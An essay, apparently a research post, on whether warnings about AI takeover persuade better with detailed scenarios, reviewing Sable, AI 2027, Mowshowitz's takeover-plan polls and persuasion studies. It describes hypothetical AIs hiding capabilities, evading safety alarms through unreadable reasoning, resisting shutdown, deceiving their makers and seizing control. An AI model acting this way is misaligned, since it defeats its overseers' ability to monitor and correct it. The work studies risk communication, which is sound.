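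Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review in Asterisk magazine, is the most developed version of this criticism. She mocked the tiny machines "with the strength of diamond", but mainly objected to fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it. Fast takeoff plays a major role in the Sable chapters, yet she found only two sentences on it in the introduction and no defence of it. She argued that "details matter" because slightly different takeover stories call for different policies. Strict limits on computer chips look sensible if one AI suddenly outclasses everything else, but if several AIs improve over years, people have more chances to catch them and learn from mistakes.

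Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, and Collier disagreed. Yudkowsky is right if the claim is only that AI could take over, which does not require fast takeoff. The opening that ends on an ordinary Tuesday, for example, involves no sudden jump. But fast takeoff looks much more like an essential step in the argument that disaster is nearly certain because humanity gets only one attempt, and Collier is right about that claim.

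Kraus objected to how little the rest of the world does in the story. Galvanic does no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers. A plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Galvanic does take some care, since it trains its models not to escape, using tricks that worked on earlier ones. But the story requires that nobody notices in time, and an alert public would be an obstacle on every route to takeover.

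Kraus thought this inattention especially implausible in a world where AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. In the book, Sable could prove it but holds back to avoid attention. By November 2026, outside evaluators were already publishing estimates of how much AI was speeding up research at a leading company. This supports Kraus's point that the world would be watching, though it might still fail to stop a dangerous system.

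So most of these reviewers ignored the details, as they were invited to, and criticized assumptions that many versions of the story would share. Calling Sable one scenario among many answers objections to its details but doesn't defend those assumptions.

### The video retelling

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours retold the story, with some changes, in a 40-minute video on its channel AI in Context. The book's Sable has a long-term memory, thinks in strings of numbers instead of words, and works as one mind spread across 200,000 processors. The video's Sable thinks in words and runs as many separate copies. It also retrains itself directly, whereas in the book it shapes its thoughts so that Galvanic's training will strengthen them. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the video* gives simplicity and similarity to current AI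 as the reasons for the changes.

The video's makers wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. They said they were not criticising the book's realism. The accompanying page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, supports parts of the plot with research on models that resist shutdown or detect that they are being tested. It also lists critiques of the book, including the one by Barnett and colleagues.

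The retelling suggests that the book's more advanced technology was a replaceable detail, but one of the changes leaves a gap in the story. In the book, a safety alarm fails because Sable's thoughts have drifted into something like a new language. People can read the thoughts of an AI that thinks in words, so a version closer to today's systems needs another explanation of why nobody noticed.

### AI 2027

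The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gives dates and numbers in its story. Daniel Kokotajlo led the project with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027, and China steals its model. AIs then take over AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of the year. When signs appear that the AIs are working against their makers, a committee must choose whether to race on or slow down. The AIs gain control of the economy and kill almost everyone in 2030 if the committee races on, while humanity narrowly survives if it slows down.

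The *AI 2027* team complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague". They argued that describing the whole picture makes a writer notice connections and questions, and that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right. Kokotajlo hoped, when he introduced the scenario on LessWrong, that it would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare.

Lifland explained this more fully to Daniel Filan in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026). He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give other people something to disagree with. The team forced itself to choose a specific goal for its AIs, although he recalled giving that choice only about a 10 or 20% chance of being right.

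He also explained why a writer can't just choose the likeliest event at every point. Suppose a very strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month. The likeliest story for any one month leaves it out. But if the months are independent, the event has about a two-in-three chance of happening at least once over three years. A story made entirely of likely events would therefore be too normal. Lifland thought AI 2027 probably had too few strange events, although adding more would have given critics "more ammo".

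While writing the second ending, the team tried for a while to describe a good outcome that would hold even if alignment took much longer than a few months, but could not find political events that seemed realistic. A summary such as "governments slow down and solve the problem" would have hidden that difficulty.

The detail also gave Filan specific points to question. He asked why a superintelligence would wait two years before killing people, and Lifland admitted that the team had not thought much about the exact timing. In their view, humanity had already lost control by the end of 2027, so the timing of the killing matters little. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, so a takeover could happen without it.

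Filan's harder question was why the AI in the story succeeds in aligning its more powerful successor when humans failed to align the AI. Lifland replied that the AI could put perhaps a thousand times as much thought into the problem, and that passing on existing goals might be easier than instilling new ones, though he was not sure about the second point. The race ending needs an answer like this, because otherwise the AI faces the same danger from its successor that humans faced from it.

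titotal, who had examined the "diamondoid" example, also criticised the model behind the dates. Lifland accepted some of the objections and changed the model, and credited another critic, Peter Johnson, with having found problems earlier. He rejected titotal's doubts about the value of such exercises. He was disappointed, though, that so few people had written good alternative scenarios, and that some readers had fixed on the exact year.

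The title *AI 2027* encouraged readers to take 2027 as the team's prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028 by publication. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it was the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Changing the date of a story means rewriting it, which takes more work than rerunning a forecasting model with new numbers. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year at publication, and that its medians had been somewhat later.

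Its forecasts first moved later and then earlier again:

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence is 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | His median moves to 2030, with coding fully automated in 2029 |
| April 2026 | His median for automated coding moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | He gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
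| November 2026 | The whole team expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines automated coding as the point when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly and added new methods, including one based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

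The team's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The team later raised this estimate to roughly 75%. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

In the November revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went much further. They relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. They calculated from this that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which put this kind of acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. They now gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top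 experts at virtually every mental task before 2028.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepted much of METR's evidence but not the conclusion. He argued that the evidence concerns the automation of AI research, while people who expect slower progress mostly doubt the next step, from an automated researcher to an AI that is better than experts at everything. That step might require collecting data in other fields, which faster AI research would not provide. The scenario depends on this step, but the evidence so far hardly tests it.

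AI 2027 partly answers the complaint that takeover claims are untestable, because anyone can compare its early chapters with what happened, and the team has published both its overestimates and its underestimates. But these comparisons mostly measure how fast AI is improving, and a scenario could be right about that and still be wrong about what the AIs would want or whether they could take control.

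### One plot, misuse and training data

A vivid story can lead people to prepare for that story alone. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that readers widely took the scenario as a recommendation, although its writers had said it was not one, and as a warning more about competition with China than about unsafe AI. The response cites an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know. This is weak evidence of the scenario's influence, since American politicians worried about China long before they read it. But both of the scenario's endings follow from the same race with China, so even two endings do little to prepare a reader for a takeover that begins some other way.

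Writers can reduce this problem by varying the assumptions. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* has five scenarios, based on whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or many compete. Each has two endings. The AI Futures Project has instead separated prediction from advice. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, explicitly recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One reader still noticed that it omits a branch in which the US government takes over the AI companies.

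A detailed scenario might also help someone carry it out. One LessWrong commenter claimed to have several plausible world-ending scenarios and had kept them private for this reason, while admitting that warnings were less persuasive without details. Another replied that anyone able to control the first superintelligent systems would already have thought of the realistic scenarios, that almost nobody else could act on them, and that open discussion might lead to protective laws.

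The reply is reasonable for stories about what an AI would do by itself. It is less reassuring where people do the killing, as they do in three of Critch and Tsimerman's five categories, because one capable group would be enough. But a writer can explain how a takeover would happen without giving technical instructions. Critch and Tsimerman, for example, concentrate on motives and the order of events. A laboratory trying to fix a weakness needs more detail, but it can get that privately.

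Finally, takeover stories may affect the AIs themselves, because developers train language models on text from the internet. *AI 2027* describes how this training produces a system that can play the part of any author. If many of the AIs in that text deceive their makers, a model might learn to play that part too. Critch and Tsimerman touch on the same idea when they say they do not want to detract from "positive self-fulfilling prophecies" about AI.

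Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested the hopeful side of this idea in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They found that training older Claude models on stories of AIs behaving well reduced misbehaviour, as did training them on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases much like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

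If good examples can improve a model's behaviour, it is more believable that bad ones could make it worse. But the result doesn't show how much harm a published takeover story does. Anthropic selected its stories and trained on them deliberately, whereas a new scenario joins a vast body of text that already includes decades of science fiction about hostile machines. Developers can also choose what to include in their training data. Writers would not avoid the problem by staying abstract, since an essay arguing that AIs would deceive people and seize power describes the same behaviour.

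## Where the two sides disagree, and what the evidence shows

People who prefer a general argument and people who prefer a specific story mostly agree about the AI itself. Both expect a superintelligence to have many ways to take over, and neither claims to know which one it would use. They disagree about human audiences, specifically whether people who attack a detail would accept the warning without that detail, whether naming a method makes the warning more convincing, and whether a story that sticks to familiar technology misleads people about the danger.

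### Whether the details are the real source of doubt

In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, ran a series of Twitter polls about a takeover scenario without the details that people usually attack. He asked readers to imagine a hostile superintelligence that was already loose on the internet, much faster than people and able to copy itself. It could not make itself smarter or invent new technology, including nanotechnology. It followed a deliberately plain ten-step plan in which it earned money, hired people, stopped other superintelligences from existing, built up power, survived attempts to shut it down, took control, automated the infrastructure and finally killed everyone. For each step, Mowshowitz asked whether it would work if the earlier ones had.

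The fourth step, preventing rival AIs, drew the most objections. Of the respondents, 43.7% thought it would work, 48.6% thought it would not, and the rest only wanted to see the results. For the plan as a whole, 34.1% expected the AI to succeed and 49.1% did not. About a third doubted even the last step, in which an AI that already runs the world tries to kill everyone.

Multiplying the acceptance rates for the steps does not give the overall figure. Mowshowitz estimated that roughly 30% of respondents rejected each of the last five steps. If the answers to each step were independent, about 7% (43.7% × 0.7⁵) would have accepted the fourth step and all the later ones. But 34.1% favoured the AI overall, so largely the same people must have objected throughout. Mowshowitz concluded that they did not really accept the premise of a much smarter and more capable AI, or that they pictured a world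 with many such AIs.

The percentages are also shares of voters, not probabilities. Someone can vote "probably" at every step and still think the whole plan unlikely, so some people who voted against the AI overall may have had no strong objection to any one step. Twitter showed Mowshowitz only the totals, so he had to guess how each person had voted.

He decided that arguing over details was "mostly a losing battle" and that details help only when they illustrate larger questions, such as how much intelligence matters. The poll partly supports this, since many respondents remained doubtful even with nanotechnology ruled out. But he did not poll a version that allowed nanotechnology, so the results can't show how many people object to nanotechnology alone. His restrictions also made the AI weaker, which may be why some respondents doubted the plan.

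The fourth step, where some respondents hesitated, is also essential. Mowshowitz accepted that an AI with equally capable rivals faces something closer to a fair fight. Karnofsky's argument from numbers is open to much the same doubt, because it requires the AIs to work together.

Mowshowitz had less to say to people who asked why, if taking power is so easy, humans don't do it more often. He suggested that people lack the skill, time and coordination, and fear retaliation, but thought these reasons should "only go so far". A reader replied that a model of the world that can't explain why people so rarely take power has a giant hole, and admitted that his own had the same hole. This objection applies to any method an AI might use, so a better example would not answer it.

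The respondents were mostly people who follow one writer on AI. Mowshowitz called the sample biased and did not claim it represented the public. He thought it could still show which steps people doubt more than others.

A survey of AI experts also suggests that much of the disagreement is about premises. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, questioned 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students and found two clusters of beliefs. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The others saw AI as an agent that people might not be able to control. Someone in the first group doubts the premises of a takeover scenario, so they have little reason to care whether the AI in it uses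 nanotechnology or hired helpers.

Field suspected that scepticism comes partly from not knowing the research. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AIs more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always switch an AI off, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. But people already worried about AI are more likely to read about how to supervise it, so the correlation does not show whether the worry or the knowledge came first. Only about a tenth of the people contacted took part, and most of the safety researchers among them came from the fellowship programme that funded the work.

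Details matter to some people, as Jessica Wen's reaction to titotal's critique showed. Some of the experts in Field's survey also objected to how their assigned reading made its case, and one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

### Whether detail makes people more or less convinced

Short arguments of any kind seem to have small and inconsistent effects. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, Katja Grace and Nathan Young of the research group AI Impacts describe polling about 570 Americans over four rounds. They asked each person how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed them one of eleven arguments, and asked again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3%.

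In the first round, when Grace and Young had listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve left them unchanged. The sample was tiny, but the direction reversed, and people who encounter these arguments in public will usually see the replies as well.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling, though some may have meant that it was a good argument about music. It ranked lower for raising estimates of the danger, but still above two of the real arguments. AI Impacts called the survey "small and scrappy" and found many of the answers hard to interpret.

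The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* summarises one of them, "catastrophic tools", as the claim that AI will speed up the development of harmful technologies and give more people access to them. The summary does not name a technology. Arguments about AI as a hostile new agent raised estimates somewhat less. This mildly supports leaving the mechanism open, though the arguments also differed in many ways besides how specific they were.

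Longer texts can have larger effects. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it, and found that it made little difference. To check that a single reading could change anyone's views, they also gave 97 people excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and serious harms from AI. These readers' views changed substantially. But they were paid, and had to pass comprehension tests for their answers to count, so they probably read more carefully than most people would.

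Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three larger online experiments in 2025. According to DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by Zurich's universities, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that warnings about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. So writers who warn of takeover need not worry about distracting individual readers from problems such as discrimination, whatever the effect on governments and funders.

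A spoken argument can change minds too. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a 35-minute conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event and matched both sets of responses for 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. They asked people to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded.

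The mean answer rose by about six points. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because attendees chose between broad ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change theirs. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

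Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an obvious interest in the result. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the book, and some may have felt pressure to agree. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they were less impressed than those who answered both, the true effect was smaller. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. They also had no comparison group that heard a different talk, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the general argument rather than any particular example.

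*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* offers more direct evidence on concrete writing. It describes a study that Tabi Ward led as an honours thesis. The team wrote several stories about harm from AI, each in two versions, one about a single victim and one giving statistics. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story. All the stories made readers more concerned, but those about individuals had a slightly larger effect (regression coefficient 0.06, p = 0.016). The researchers attributed the difference to vividness, because readers found the individual stories more vivid.

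The topics they list include biased facial recognition, deepfakes and harmful chatbots, but not takeover. The most compelling story, and the only one they describe as hypothetical, was about a single victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That is some evidence that a story can be compelling before anything like it has happened. One LessWrong commenter doubted that the finding applied to takeover, where being too specific seemed to backfire, but gave no data.

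The team's advice also shows that an argument can be vivid without explaining how AIs would take over. They suggest replacing one of the field's stock examples, in which someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell, with the idea that AIs could earn money, rent hardware and grow into a population of billions. The replacement is essentially Karnofsky's argument, which is easy to picture but leaves open how the AIs would win. The team did not test either passage.

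*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that existential risk was the least compelling of six message themes overall, a less encouraging result for anyone who wants to talk about takeover at all. The study tested 18 messages, three per theme, on 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this fifteen times. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

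This method ranks messages against each other, so a low score does not mean that a message had no effect. The messages also differed in theme and rhetorical approach, so the ranking does not show whether existential risk would have done better with more or less detail about the mechanism. Personal stories did not always rank high. One of the weakest messages, on mental health, was a one-line story about someone whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real.

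Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people cannot relate a swarm of nanomachines to anything in their own lives, and that readers who underestimate exponential growth will find *AI 2027* unrealistic. Both ideas are plausible, but the four say they have no direct experimental evidence for applying this psychology to AI. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, a third for the campaign agency Blue State, and the fourth for the Centre for Future Generations. They wanted messages that would get people to sign petitions or contact politicians, and a message can do that without teaching people much about takeover.

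Field's expert survey came closer to comparing a story with an argument. Each respondent read one of four texts: an essay on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, a vivid near-future account by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that avoided existential risk. Respondents rated Russell's essay the most plausible, but Field found no significant difference in how much the texts changed people's beliefs. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. The texts also differed in author, subject and age.

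### How detail affects judgments of probability

Research in psychology suggests that detail can work in either direction. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied what they called the conjunction fallacy. Two things cannot be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

People break this rule when the added detail makes a better story. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts, about the coming year. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The average estimate was 0.14% for the first event and 0.47% for the second, although the second is only one way the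 first could happen. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations that they might not have thought of themselves.

Steven Sloman and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004). They compared people's estimates for a broad category, such as death from disease, with estimates for the same category with examples listed, such as death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease". Both descriptions cover the same deaths, but people gave lower estimates when the listed examples were untypical, and about the same estimates when they were typical. Sloman and colleagues thought that people judge a category mainly by its typical members, so weak examples draw attention away from stronger ones.

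Neither experiment involved AI, so applying their results to nanotechnology is an inference. A story in which an AI designs microscopic machines and uses them to kill everyone supplies a cause, as the invasion of Poland did, and could make takeover seem more likely than the claim that AI might take over somehow. But a speaker in a debate who says that an AI would use "nanotechnology, or something cleverer" gives an untypical example followed by a catch-all, which could make takeover seem less likely than if the speaker had named nothing.

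Because of the conjunction fallacy, a persuasive story can also make readers reason worse. If they rate the nanotechnology story as more probable than they would rate takeover by any means, they have made a mistake, even if their new estimate is closer to the truth.

### Whether a modest story misleads

Mowshowitz had doubts about his own exercise. He made the AI's plan plain and human-like so that nobody could accuse it of magic, but he worried that people would assume the AI had no other abilities and imagine an underdog film in which humanity wins. He thought the picture became less realistic the more he matched people's instincts about realism, and he wondered whether the exercise was "somewhat dishonest and rather foolish". Yudkowsky had a similar worry about film plots when he refused to replace nanotechnology with a pandemic.

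The poll is consistent with this warning, since nearly half of the respondents did not favour a superintelligence that had every human skill and ran much faster than people. But the poll had no second group who read about a stronger AI, so nobody can tell whether the modest plan made respondents overconfident or whether they already were. Mowshowitz also described the opposite problem, in which people dismiss nanotechnology and the danger along with it. Writers don't know which of these risks is larger when they choose which scenario to describe.

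Whether a concrete scenario misleads depends largely on how capable its AI is meant to be. Mowshowitz's scenario assumes a superintelligence without its most important advantages, so readers who forget that assumption will underestimate what a superintelligence could do. Karnofsky's AIs are no better than skilled people, so it is reasonable to describe them using ordinary methods. Such AIs might also arrive before more capable ones. The 80,000 Hours video keeps Sable close to current technology for much the same reason. It misleads only if viewers take Sable's abilities as the limit of what any later AI could do.

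Trippenbach and colleagues would focus much more on familiar concerns, campaigning on jobs, children and relationships. They hope that public anger over present harms will lead to laws that also help prevent catastrophe, such as mandatory testing before release and independent audits. They accept that it might instead lead to shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots. People can join such a campaign without believing anything false. But a voter who has heard only about chatbots and children has no particular reason to ask whether an operator could still shut down a large population of AIs, and might be satisfied with a law that ignores the question.

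### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied only how specifically a text describes the takeover mechanism. Existing studies compare texts with different themes, authors or arguments, or compare descriptions of individual victims with statistics. Researchers could test the effect of specificity by randomly assigning readers to versions of one text that have the same length, style, premises and ending.

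| Version | Treatment of the method |
|---|---|
| General | No method, only the argument that a capable AI would find one |
| Familiar | One method based on existing technology |
| Exotic | One method based on molecular nanotechnology |
| Several | A few methods in brief, labelled as examples |

Researchers would need more than one set of texts, so that the result did not depend on a single good or bad story. They should also ask readers separately how likely AI is to try to take over and how likely it is to succeed if it tries, since a mechanism is mainly relevant to the second question. They could test for the conjunction fallacy by asking some readers how likely takeover is by the named method and others how likely it is by any method. They could test Mowshowitz's warning by asking readers what else the AI might have done, and whether blocking the method in the text would have stopped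 it.

Half of each group should then read an expert's criticism of their version. For the general text, this would be the complaint that it cannot be tested, and for the exotic one, something like titotal's account of the failed work on diamond. This step matters because critics reply in real debates, and Grace and Young's first round suggests that replies can undo an argument's effect. A second survey some weeks later would show whether any change lasted.

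The effects may well be small. Researchers would need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, or roughly 12,500 people for all eight. That is expensive but feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than 10,000. If readers of the exotic version ended up less convinced than readers of the general version after each group read criticism of its version, naming nanotechnology would have done lasting damage. The long argument over diamondoid would have mattered much less than either side supposed if both groups ended up equally convinced.
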